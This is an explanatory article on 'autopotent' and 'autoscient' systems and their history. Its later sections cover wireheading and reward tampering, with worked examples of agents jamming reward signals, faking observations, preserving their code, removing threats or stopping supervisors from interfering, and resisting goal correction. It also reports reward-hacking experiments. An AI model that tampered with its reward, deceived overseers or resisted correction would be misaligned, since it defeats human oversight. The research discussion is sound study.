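# Autopotent and Autoscient Systems: Complete Power over Oneself and Complete Knowledge of Oneself

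## What the two terms mean and where they came from

An autopotent system has complete power over itself and complete knowledge of itself. An autoscient system has complete knowledge of its own inner workings, whether or not it can change them. The words are modeled on "omnipotent" and "omniscient", with the Greek prefix "auto-" (self) replacing the Latin "omni-" (all). They can apply to anything with inner workings to know or change, such as a computer program, an artificial mind, or a person with unusual access to their own brain.

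The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "autopotent" in late 1996 or early 1997. "Autoscient" followed about a year later, and a glossary from the period attributes it to Mitchell Porter. Both men posted to the Extropians list, an email forum for transhumanists, who hold that technology can and should change the human condition. Neither word became a standard term in philosophy or computer science, although both fields study how far a system can know and change itself.

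### Bostrom's definition

The definition appears in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), an essay in which Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, urged philosophers to take up forecasting. He offered the motives of a superintelligence as a sample problem. He used "superintelligence" to mean a cognitive system that drastically outperforms the best living humans in every way, including social skills and wisdom.

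Bostrom calls a system autopotent if it has both full control over its internal machinery and complete self-knowledge. He imagines a superintelligence that might rewire itself with a sophisticated robot arm or use more direct means, such as rewriting its own program. Complete self-knowledge here means that the system has "a good general understanding of its own architecture", of the kind a superb neuroscientist might have once neuroscience has matured. The knowledge need not be complete "in the mathematical sense".

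Because of that limit, "complete" knowledge in Bostrom's sense is closer to expertise than to knowledge of every detail. A superb neuroscientist knows what the regions of the brain do, how cells signal to each other and what a given drug or injury is likely to cause, but does not know the strength of every connection in their own head and cannot predict exactly what they will think next week. The power has no such limit, since the system could rewire itself "any way it wanted".

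Bostrom thought it plausible that superintelligences would tend to be autopotent. He argued that they would easily obtain self-knowledge and might obtain self-power, either because people allowed it or through their own cunning. The claim about self-knowledge is reasonable if it means general understanding, since a very capable system with its own design documents could study them as an engineer would. Any stricter kind of knowledge would need a separate argument, which Bostrom did not give. He called his views on the subject "naive, oversimplified and very preliminary".

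Bostrom used the word in the essay to argue that a system of this kind, if it wanted only pleasure, would switch the pleasure on directly. In 2008 he used it again to describe people able to redesign their own minds.

### The glossary and Porter's word

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist and a regular on the Extropians list, kept an online glossary of the movement's terms. A copy survives as the *Lexicon of Terms*, on a page recommending it as "helpful lingo" for science-fiction settings. The *Lexicon* defines an "autopotent" system as one with "complete power and knowledge over itself", and credits the word to Bostrom's essay, with the year 1996. It defines an "autoscient" system as one with "complete knowledge of its inner workings". It credits that word to Mitchell Porter, "originally in the form auto-omniscient", and dates it to January 1998.

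Good evidence links this copy to Sandberg. The letter D page of Sandberg's own list, on the *Transhuman Page*, still exists, and its entries closely match the copy, from "deanimalize" to "diamondoid". The entry *Transhuman* in the science-fiction project Orion's Arm also refers to Sandberg's list, calling it "Transhumanist Terminology". Words seem to have reached the list through conversation. In a January 1999 message, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another regular, asked whether "Anders" had added a certain term to the vocabulary list.

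Porter's message using the word has not been found, so the definition rests on the glossary. Porter was active on the list at the right time. In *Recent thoughts*, posted in November 1997, Porter forecast that within five years machines would build things molecule by molecule. The glossary also credits Porter with other coinages, including a 1995 word for a planet-sized computer so large that only the pressure of its own radiation keeps it from collapsing.

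In *Six theses on superintelligence* (2001), Porter proposed a "general theory of self-enhancement" and treated it as a problem in theoretical computer science. Porter guessed that the best general strategy for raising one's own intelligence would resemble calculating closer and closer approximations to Chaitin's halting probability. This is the chance that a computer fed random instructions will eventually stop, and no program can compute it exactly. Someone who thought in these terms might well have meant "complete knowledge" strictly, but the text appeared three years after the word "autoscient" and does not define it.

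Both terms now have other uses. Orion's Arm's *Autosentience, Autoscience* describes fictional minds that can view and revise all their own processing. It also raises a difficulty, because awareness of all one's processing would have to include that awareness itself. Autoscience is also the name of a startup whose software agents read research papers and run machine-learning experiments, as Semafor reported in 2026, but the company's name is unrelated to Porter's term.

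### 1996 or 1997

The sources give different years for the term "autopotent". The glossary dates it to 1996, but the essay is dated 9 April 1997, with revisions on 21 October 1997 and 19 September 1998. According to *Some additional old, moldy items*, Bostrom's list of early writings, the essay did not appear in print until 2000, in the journal *Colloquia Manilana*.

The list's archive holds an earlier version of the definition than the essay. Bostrom posted it to the Extropians list on 28 January 1997, in almost the same words, in a message titled *Superintelligences' motivation*. The message's full headers confirm the date and Bostrom's address at the London School of Economics. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the new term in a reply on 3 February, and Bostrom answered a day later. By 29 July, Sandberg was using the term too. When someone on the list asked for a glossary of the Singularity,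 the supposed point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future unrecognisable, Sandberg (1997) pointed to the web collection and named "autopotent" among the relevant terms.

The glossary's date is possible, because Bostrom writes that NASA announced traces of life in a Martian meteorite "a few months" before the first version of the paper. The announcement came in August 1996, so the first version dates from the end of 1996 or the very start of 1997. Bostrom also thanks Sandberg for discussion or comments, so Sandberg could have seen an early draft and dated the word by it.

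It could equally be a mistake, since the glossary's years differ between versions. The entry "death forward", for a person who changes so fast that continuity is lost, is dated 1997 on Sandberg's own page and 1996 in the surviving copy. No dated text from 1996 containing the word "autopotent" has turned up. Bostrom was using the word by 28 January 1997, and 1997 is the year to cite for the essay.

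Sandberg's message of July 1997 lists terms alphabetically and goes from "autopotent" to "biological fundamentalism" without including "autoscient". This is consistent with "autoscient" being coined in January 1998, but it is weak evidence, since Sandberg was choosing terms relevant to one request and may have left others out.

### How the terms overlap

Autopotence already includes self-knowledge, so the two terms are not simply one for power and one for knowledge. How they relate depends on whose wording one follows.

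Both glossary entries require complete knowledge of oneself, and the entry for "autopotent" leaves out Bostrom's comparison with a neuroscientist. Under these definitions, every autopotent system is also autoscient, but an autoscient system need not be autopotent. For example, a chess program burned into a chip that nobody can rewrite could include a routine that displays any part of the program and explains what it does. The program might then know its own workings completely but have no power to change them.

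The first implication also fails under Bostrom's wording. A system could rewire itself freely and understand its own design as well as any expert, yet not know the details of its inner workings that Porter's definition seems to require. It would be autopotent but not autoscient. Anyone who meets "autopotent" only in the glossary will therefore think it means something stronger than Bostrom's original idea.

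Neither definition is formal. Bostrom did not specify a class of machines or a test for whether a machine has the property, and the glossary's one-line entry for "autoscient" doesn't either. The word "complete" causes most of the difficulty, because no one can prove that complete self-knowledge is possible or impossible without first deciding what it is knowledge of.

### What "complete" could mean

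In computing, a program is the list of instructions that a machine follows. Its state consists of the values in the machine's memory and the machine's place in the instructions at a given moment. A program can stay the same for years while the state changes millions of times a second. On most computers the program is also stored in memory, so strictly speaking it is part of the state, but the distinction is still useful. In a language model, the parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training, serve as most of the program, and the values the model computes while reading a particular text are part of its state.

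The table separates five things a system might know about itself and three powers it might have over itself. Neither Bostrom nor Porter drew these distinctions. The examples use a lift controller, a small computer that decides which floor a lift visits next.

| Sense | What the system has | In the lift controller |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of architecture | An understanding of its main parts and how they work together | It can explain that one part collects calls, another puts them in order and a third drives the motor |
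| Self-description | A full statement of its own program | It can print every instruction it runs on |
| Knowledge of present state | Every value it holds at this moment | It can list all waiting calls, the lift's recorded position and the instruction now running |
| Self-prediction | Advance knowledge of what it will do or conclude | Given a list of calls, it can tell which floor it will serve last before it has worked through them |
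| Knowledge of soundness | Assurance that its reasoning leads only to truths | It can establish that whenever it concludes "the shaft is clear", the shaft is clear |
| Write access | The ability to change any part of itself | It can overwrite any instruction or stored value |
| Full reach | The ability to enter any possible internal state | It can get from its present state to every combination of values its memory could hold |
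| Effective choice | The ability to pick the change that has the wanted effect | It wants shorter waits and can find an alteration that shortens them |

It is easy to have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An engineer can understand the lift controller's architecture without having seen a line of its program. A technician can copy out every value in its memory, and so know its state exactly, without knowing what any of the values mean. People can predict some of their own behaviour well, such as what they will have for breakfast, without knowing anything about the cells that produce it. And having a program's full listing does not guarantee knowing whether the program reasons correctly, since programmers often read their own code and miss the errors in it.

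Bostrom's definition requires only knowledge of a system's architecture. Porter's phrase "inner workings" naturally covers the architecture and the program, probably the present state, and less clearly future behaviour. The older form "auto-omniscient" suggests the strongest reading, that a system knows every truth about itself, including its future and the soundness of its reasoning. No surviving text shows whether Porter intended that reading or dropped the "omni" to avoid it.

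Write access to every part of a system also does not guarantee that the system can reach every arrangement of those parts. In the fifteen puzzle, a tray of sliding numbered tiles with one gap, a player can bring any single tile to any square, but only half of all the arrangements are reachable from a given start. Bostrom's robot arm has a similar problem because the machine it rewires also drives it. If the arm cuts the circuit that controls it, it stops before finishing the work. A careful system could leave that circuit until last or have a second arm finish the job, but in either case it needs a plan as well as access to its parts.

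### Editing a program one cannot read

A person can be able to change something without being able to choose the right change. Suppose a clerk has a payroll program that deducts 20 percent in tax, and wants it to deduct 25 percent. The program is 1,000 bytes long, and each byte is a unit of computer memory that can hold any of 256 values. The clerk can use an editor to see each byte as a number and replace it with any other, but cannot read machine code.

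The clerk has complete write access. The clerk also has full reach over the file, since enough edits can turn it into any of the 256<sup>1000</sup> possible files of that length, a number with 2,409 digits. One of those files is the payroll program with the correct rate, but nothing in the editor shows which one.

Guessing is unlikely to find the right edit. There are 255,000 ways to change exactly one byte, because each of the 1,000 bytes has 255 other possible values. If the rate is stored in a single byte as the number 20, only one of those changes turns it into 25. Most of the others will have no visible effect, alter some other figure or stop the program. If setting the new rate requires changing two particular bytes together, there are about 32.5 billion pairs of edits to choose from.

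If the clerk is then given a note that reads "tax rate: byte 412", one edit is enough, even though the clerk still understands nothing about the other 999 bytes. Effective choice therefore requires knowing what the change will do, not knowing everything about the system. A general understanding of the architecture, the kind Bostrom had in mind, often provides this knowledge, because a person who knows how a system is laid out knows where to look.

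Testing is another source of that knowledge. The clerk could try one edit after another on last month's wages and keep the first that gives the right deductions. This doesn't require reading the code, but it takes a great many trials. Even if the edited program gives correct figures for last month, it may still go wrong in December, when the staff receive a bonus.

The clerk stands outside the program, an advantage that a self-modifying system may lack. If an edit ruins the file, the clerk notices and restores the old copy. A system that edits itself may damage the faculty it would use to notice the damage. An edit that spoils its judgement could lead it to accept the result, so a backup helps only if whatever decides when to restore it is still intact.

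### Proof, consistency and soundness

Bostrom's phrase "in the mathematical sense" and the idea of soundness in the table both come from logic. A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs can be checked mechanically. The axioms are statements taken as starting points, and the rules determine which statements follow from which. A proof of a statement is a finite list of statements that ends with it, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones.

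In a small fragment of arithmetic, for example, S means "the number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two axioms describe addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we substitute S0 for x and 0 for y in the second axiom, which gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). The first axiom gives S0 + 0 = S0, and substituting that into the previous equation gives S0 + S0 = SS0. A program can check each step by comparing strings of symbols, without using what the symbols mean.

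A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent theory proves every statement. Suppose a theory proves both A and not-A, and let B be any statement. From A, the theory can prove "A or B". From "A or B" and not-A, it can prove B. An inconsistent theory therefore proves both "this change to my program is safe" and "this change to my program is not safe".

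A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its denial cannot both be true. A consistent theory can still be unsound. For example, if the lift controller reasons from the axiom "the lift is at floor 3" when the lift is at floor 2, its conclusions may agree with each other, but some of them will be false.

Logicians call a theory complete when, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its denial. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal theory with a modest amount of arithmetic is complete in this sense, which is presumably why Bostrom set the mathematical meaning aside. The result does not by itself rule out more limited kinds of self-knowledge. A theory that leaves some question about numbers open may still contain a correct statement of every instruction in a lift controller. It is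 harder to be sure that a theory is sound than to know the text of a program. Finding no contradiction in a million proofs does not rule out one in the next, and even a guarantee of consistency would not establish which floor the lift is on.

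## A superintelligence that can switch on its own reward

Bostrom introduced the autopotent system to ask what could motivate it. He argued that giving it something like pleasure whenever it does well, much as people train dogs with food and pay staff with wages, would fail because the system has full control over its own machinery and could produce the pleasure itself.

AI researchers say a system is wireheading when it produces its reward signal directly instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. The idea goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. As Africa and Ting recount in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. The rats needed someone else to fit the electrodes,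 but an autopotent system could give itself direct control of its reward.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom imagined people asking an autopotent superintelligence to solve a difficult physics problem and promising it pleasure if it succeeds. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system's only final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is to experience pleasure. Solving the problem matters to it only as a means.
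2. The system understands its own architecture, so it can see that there is a shorter way to the pleasure than physics.
3. It controls its own machinery, so it can take that way. It could even put itself into exactly the state it would have been in after solving the problem.
4. Pleasure that it switches on directly can be as intense as its machinery allows and can last indefinitely, so the promised reward offers nothing better.
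5. It therefore switches on the pleasure and ignores the problem, provided it is convinced that its human supervisors will not interfere.

Bostrom concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist", meaning an agent that cares only about its own pleasure. The word "stable" is puzzling, because a system that has switched on maximal pleasure has no reason to do anything else and might stay in that state for as long as its hardware lasts. The argument better supports the conclusion that such a system would be useless, because nobody could get it to work by offering it pleasure.

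Bostrom's main remedy is to give the system an external final goal, meaning a goal about the world outside itself. If the goal is to solve the physics problem, neither feeling pleased nor falsely believing that the problem is solved would achieve it. The system would know this in advance, so it would work on the problem. His other remedy keeps a role for pleasure and pain but adds stability as a value in its own right: "don't rewire your own motivation centre!"

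He also warned that human tastes are a poor guide to what a system would do if it could attach pleasure to any activity. Some people expect superintelligences to devote themselves to intellectual or spiritual pursuits for enjoyment, but such a system could just as well attach pleasure to something practical.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, has ten days and a stack of physics problems. Each day it works, it has a 60 percent chance of solving one. An examiner sends it a reward signal of 1 for a day with a solved problem and 0 for any other day.

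The agent can also spend the first day altering itself. It can jam the reward signal so that it reads 1 every day from then on, or it can replace its goal with one that gives every day a score of 1 whatever happens. An agent with the new goal has nothing left to gain, so we assume it sits idle.

Three agents face this choice. The reward maximiser adds up the signals it will receive. The future-goal agent starts with the goal of getting problems solved, but scores each day by whatever goal it will have on that day. The present-goal agent starts with the same goal and scores every day by the goal it has now.

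| Option | Reward maximiser | Future-goal agent | Present-goal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for ten days | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Jam the signal | 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Replace the goal | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Ten days of work produce an average of 10 × 0.6 = 6 solved problems and a reward of 6. If the reward maximiser jams the signal, it collects 1 on each of the nine remaining days, for a total of 9. The other two agents don't care about the signal, so after jamming it they would go back to work and solve an average of only 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 problems. Replacing the goal gives the reward maximiser nothing, because the examiner doesn't reward an idle agent. The future-goal agent scores the nine idle days by its new goal and gets 9, while the present-goal agent scores them 0 because no physics gets done.

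Only the present-goal agent does the task. The other two alter themselves in different ways, so a safeguard against one alteration might not work against the other.

A reward maximiser that is a more capable physicist will still choose jamming if the period is long enough. If it solves a problem on 95 percent of days, it will choose to work over a 10-day period, because work brings in 9.5 and jamming brings in 9. Over 100 days, work brings in 95 and jamming 99. With a success rate of *p*, jamming is better once the number of days exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), which is 20 days for a 95 percent success rate. Bostrom's point that the pleasure could last indefinitely therefore matters to the argument.

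Africa and Ting proved a version without the set-up day. Suppose an action that is always available gives the maximum reward of 1, and honest work gives at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. Then each step of honest work loses the agent at least 1 − *r* on average. The agent can never make up this loss, because no future is better than receiving the maximum reward forever.

Bostrom's condition about supervisors also matters. If the supervisors will notice the jammed signal and shut the agent down at the end of the fourth day, jamming brings in only 3, and the reward maximiser does better by working. It would do better still by jamming the signal and stopping the supervisors from interfering.

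### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can tamper with their own inputs. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything.

The agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run it, so the analysis concerns the behaviour of perfect reasoners. Ring and Orseau presented most of their results as arguments rather than full proofs. They compared four agents:

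- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward, which arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gains utility by reaching a goal, and gains more by reaching it sooner. Its goal is a condition on what it observes, such as seeing the words "problem solved" on a screen. Faking the right observations is usually quicker than bringing them about, so it uses the box.
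- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the box produce a sequence that is trivial to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as it can. Observations that it wrote itself cannot teach it about the world beyond the box, so it has no lasting use for the box.

The reinforcement-learning agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box, and *r* the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box has an expected reward of at least *P* per step. Not using it has an expected reward of at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), assuming perfect reward in worlds without a box. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). For an agent that earns 0.6 a day from physics, that threshold is about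 71 percent.

This agent can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it still sees the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so the agent could lose it. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a program that always does the same thing, they argued that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. It already has the maximum reward and needs only to protect that arrangement. The goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A wireheading system with supervisors is therefore not necessarily passive and harmless.

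They suggested that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to general artificial intelligence, since it alone behaves as designed. This recommendation is weaker than the analysis behind it, because an agent that values only learning would not deceive itself but would have no reason to avoid an informative experiment that hurts someone.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

The present-goal agent in the example refuses to replace its goal because doing so would leave the physics undone. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems would reason this way. Each would have a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how strongly the system prefers it. They would protect this function from modification and protect the systems that measure their utility from corruption. Omohundro pointed out that if a system alters the description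 of its goals in the wrong way, its later actions may fail to achieve its present goals, which it would currently see as a catastrophe.

A system also needs to know its goals before it can protect them. In his talk *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro expected self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals. For instance, a chess player that also wants to play checkers has to decide how much each game counts.

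Bostrom's pleasure-seeker has pleasure as its final goal throughout. It gives up only the physics problem, which was just a means to pleasure, so it is not a counterexample to goal preservation.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the agent's utility function or policy for the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. The agent can make essentially any such change at any time. This assumption deliberately overestimates what real systems can do and comes close to Bostrom's idea of self-power.

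The agent values a future by adding up the utility of each step, with later steps counting for less. If the discount factor is γ, a number between 0 and 1, the total is the first step's utility, plus γ times the second's, plus γ² times the third's, and so on. Everitt and colleagues compared three ways of doing this sum:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then, like the future-goal agent above. Its best plan is to adopt a function that gives 1 to everything. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest possible. With γ = 0.9, it is 10.
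- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if altering itself would not affect them. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that its later actions will follow from whatever policy it has by then.

In the physics example, suppose the ignorant agent could replace its goal while still doing a normal day's work. It would expect to solve 6 problems whether or not it replaced the goal. But if it did replace the goal, it would stop after the first day, having solved an average of 0.6.

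The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by this standard, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers adopting a policy that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of happening, so adopting that policy would lower its expected total compared with keeping the old one. An optimal agent would not make that choice, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

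Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had earlier shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues showed that under every optimal policy, the agent can still modify itself, but only in ways that do no harm by its original standard. This guarantee is more useful because a designer usually cannot control which of several equally good policies an agent ends up with.

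The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must choose perfectly and know what each change to itself will do. The payroll clerk in the previous section, who can edit any byte but cannot read the program, lacks this knowledge. The agent's utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe must not depend on the modifications. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to.

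The theorem does not guarantee that the goal is a good one. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface, which lets it set its utility to 1 for ever by typing a certain command. A hedonistic agent would type the command, while a realistic agent would not, because its future self would play worse chess. But the theorem does not rule out the realistic agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for this kind of tampering and treat a change of goal separately.

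The reward maximiser in the table is a realistic agent. Its present goal is to receive a high signal, and it fixes the signal at a high value because it keeps that goal. Judging the future by present goals therefore does not prevent this when the present goal is the reward itself. The agent also needs an external goal, which is Bostrom's remedy.

Goal preservation has exceptions even for capable agents. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it "goal-content integrity" and restricted it to final goals, since any sensible agent will change its intermediate aims as it learns. He then listed reasons why an agent might deliberately change a final goal. If others can inspect its goals, it might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they will trade with it. It might want to please or frustrate others who prefer it to have different goals. It might have a final goal about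 its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete a part of its utility function because storing it would use more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth.

### Whether a goal can be external

A system that observes the world only through its own internal states might seem unable to have an external goal. It would have to store the goal inside itself and check it against internal evidence, and an autopotent system can alter both. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent fails in this way. Its goal appears to be about the world, but its utility function depends only on its observations, so the agent can get full utility by faking those observations.

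The difficulty is smaller if the system evaluates its plans before it acts on them. For example, a parent wants a child to be safe at school but cannot see the child, and so relies on a mental picture of where the child is. Someone offers to install a screen that will always show the child playing happily, and to make the parent forget that the footage is fake. The parent uses the mental picture they have now, before any tampering, to judge whether the child would be safer, and refuses because the child would not be.

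In 2012, Hibbard proposed building agents with model-based utility functions, which assign utility to the state of the world as the agent's model represents it, instead of to raw observations. This approach requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

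It is harder to make sure that the goal refers to the right thing in the model. Suppose the system learned what "solved" means from problems that an examiner had marked. "The solution is correct" fits those examples, but so does "the examiner marks it correct". A system that learned the second meaning would have an unintended goal, even though the goal is about the outside world, and would achieve it by changing the examiner's files.

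### Whether a ban on rewiring blocks repairs

Bostrom's other remedy, placing value on stability, can do harm if it is too broad. Suppose the physics agent can spend its first day on a genuine repair that raises its daily chance of success from 60 to 80 percent. It would then solve 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 problems on average instead of 6.

Any fixed penalty for rewiring that is large enough to stop the reward maximiser from jamming its signal also stops it from making any repair. Jamming gains the agent 3 points over honest work, so the penalty must be more than 3. The repair gains only 1.2, so the agent will refuse that too. Other numbers give the same result, because no repair that takes a day can bring in more reward than a signal jammed at its maximum.

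Bostrom's wording was narrower and covered only the mechanisms of control and evaluation, so a system could still fix its memory or arithmetic. But Everitt and colleagues warned that it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only the useful modifications. Their realistic agent does not need a ban, because it judges changes by its present goal. It accepts a faster way of computing the same decisions and rejects a change that would interfere with that goal.

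The ban also depends on whether the agent judges its options by its present goals or its future ones. A future-goal agent could delete the stability value along with the rest of its goals, and its new goals would give it no reason to object. Only an agent that judges by its present values has a reason to leave the ban in place.

Neither remedy makes it easier to repair a mistaken goal. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues noted that an agent meant to learn its values gradually may prefer to freeze the ones it has, and that an agent meant to try unfamiliar actions to learn about its world may switch off that behavior because it lowers expected utility.

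### Whether trained systems want reward

Bostrom's first step assumes that pleasure is the system's final goal. Most current AI systems get whatever goals they have from training, and whether they care about reward at all is an open question. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores the system's behaviour and adjusts the system's parameters to make highly scored behaviour more likely. This score is the reward, and it may shape the system without becoming one of its goals.

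Alex Turner defended that view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In his main example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, which are mostly about rubbish. The robot may later discover that the button controls its training. But it would also see that if it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is, which is a bad result by its present values. Goal preservation would therefore give it a reason not to wirehead.

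Turner accepted that AIXI would wirehead, but denied that real trained systems approximate AIXI. He also rejected the inference that training which selects for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but most people do not make that their aim in life.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever will lead to reward tends to outperform trying to complete the task, so training would favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, answered that a system might come to value the task early on, while task and reward still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change its values. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible where task and reward constantly differ slightly. In training on human ratings, for example, a system can almost always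 get a slightly better rating by thinking about what the rater will like.

Turner later wrote in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that he had underestimated how much language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reward-seeking thoughts can therefore be present from the start, and training can strengthen them. He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a true reward optimizer, which he distinguished from a system that finds unintended ways to satisfy a test. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that gradually led models towards tampering, a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

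The boundary is not always clear. A commenter on the post described a system that was supposed to make a function run faster but overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Turner's definition also does not cover some motives close to reward-seeking. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, describes a possible system that wants developers to select it for deployment, even if that means giving up reward.

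Africa and Ting recently trained two small language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to perform a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an outside measure set the reward. When a model summarised news articles and its own grades set its reward, the reward soon reached about 0.95 out of 1, while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the model gave no grades and an outside measure set the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

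Only part of the inflated grading came from control over the reward. The self-rewarding models overrated their summaries by about 0.92, but models without that control still overrated theirs by about 0.55. The experiment shows that a system whose output controls its own reward can end up wireheading without planning to. It does not show that the models wanted reward. Training strengthened high grades because they produced reward, as Turner's account predicts.

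In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing motives. They trained models on synthetic documents to make them believe that a grader rewards behaviour that conflicts with what users or developers want, then measured whose preference the models followed. The tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning. In a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percent, against 33 percent in the unmodified model. These results mean that training can bring a model closer to the reward-driven system that Bostrom assumed, although following a grader's preferences is still far from overwriting the reward signal.

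## People who can redesign their own minds

Bostrom thought the power to alter oneself would matter for people as well as machines. In the 1997 essay, he discussed technologies that let people modify their own desires, such as psychoactive drugs. He expected these technologies to change which of our desires have the most influence.

### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire for something such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. Today a smoker may have that wish for years and go on smoking. If a drug could remove the craving, a smoker with that wish could take it. Bostrom concluded that "our first-order desires will be determined by our second-order desires".

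He thought this could make the distant future much easier to predict. As people gain power over the world, more of it depends on what they want, which will in turn depend on what they want to want. A forecaster would then mainly need to know the limits set by physics and the higher-order desires of whoever has the most power when the technology arrives.

If influential people share only a few of these desires, civilisation can settle into only a few states, which Bostrom called attractors. His tentative candidates included the greatest total pleasure, deep spiritual experience, maximal reproduction and annihilation. He left out pursuits such as golf, because people presumably play for fun and could have more fun by stimulating their reward centres directly.

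The timing matters because early users of the technology could make their own values permanent. Bostrom imagined a civilisation in which one of two roughly equally likely religions will emerge. The one that emerges uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its followers and win converts, takes over the planet, and eventually rebuilds much of the cosmos to suit its values.

Even so, knowing a person's second-order desires is not always enough to predict how they will act, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for the wish that a particular desire move one to act. Bostrom's forecast depends on second-order volitions, because these bear on behaviour.

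The forecast also assumes that people will edit their minds according to their second-order desires. Suppose a smoker has a 5 percent chance each evening of wanting to quit strongly enough to delete her craving. The chance that the craving survives 100 evenings is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 percent. She has to want to quit that strongly only once, whereas without the technology she would have to resist the craving every evening.

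But she could use the same technology to delete her wish to quit. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance each evening that she gets tired of feeling guilty and deletes that wish instead. The chance that she deletes the craving first is then 5/(5 + 10), or one in three. First-order desires can therefore determine second-order ones too, so a forecaster would need to know how strong each desire is when people can edit it.

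### The Plastic World

In *Dignity and Enhancement*, Bostrom (2008) imagined a future he called the Plastic World, in which technology has reached its limits and everyone is superintelligent and autopotent. These people have "complete power over and operational understanding of themselves", and can take on any internal state they choose. They can become a tree, or have the sensations of a dolphin swimming in the sea. They also control their surroundings much as a programmer controls a virtual world. They can make a redwood forest vanish, build an exact copy somewhere else and fill it with dragons.

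Unlike the 1997 definition, which was about rewiring, this one is about the results people can get, so it requires full reach and effective choice as well as write access. "Operational understanding" suggests that they know how to produce a given state.

Their power is limited by other people. Someone in the Plastic World may want another person's love, respect or company, but cannot get it just by rearranging matter. Resources would also run short if the population grew exponentially. Bostrom accepted that such a person might be "very far from omnipotent".

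People often judge a character trait partly by how someone came to have it. Bostrom compared someone born calm, someone who became calm through long psychological growth, and someone who is calm because of the antidepressant Paxil. He allowed that effort might add something to the second person's calm. He thought the third person's calm could still be their own if they chose the drug themselves, used it consistently and acted on their deepest wishes. He suggested that a trait someone has deliberately chosen may belong to them more fully than one they were born with.

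These differences would matter less in the Plastic World:

- **Effort:** Anyone can become calm immediately, so years of practice are an optional route to a state that was available from the start.
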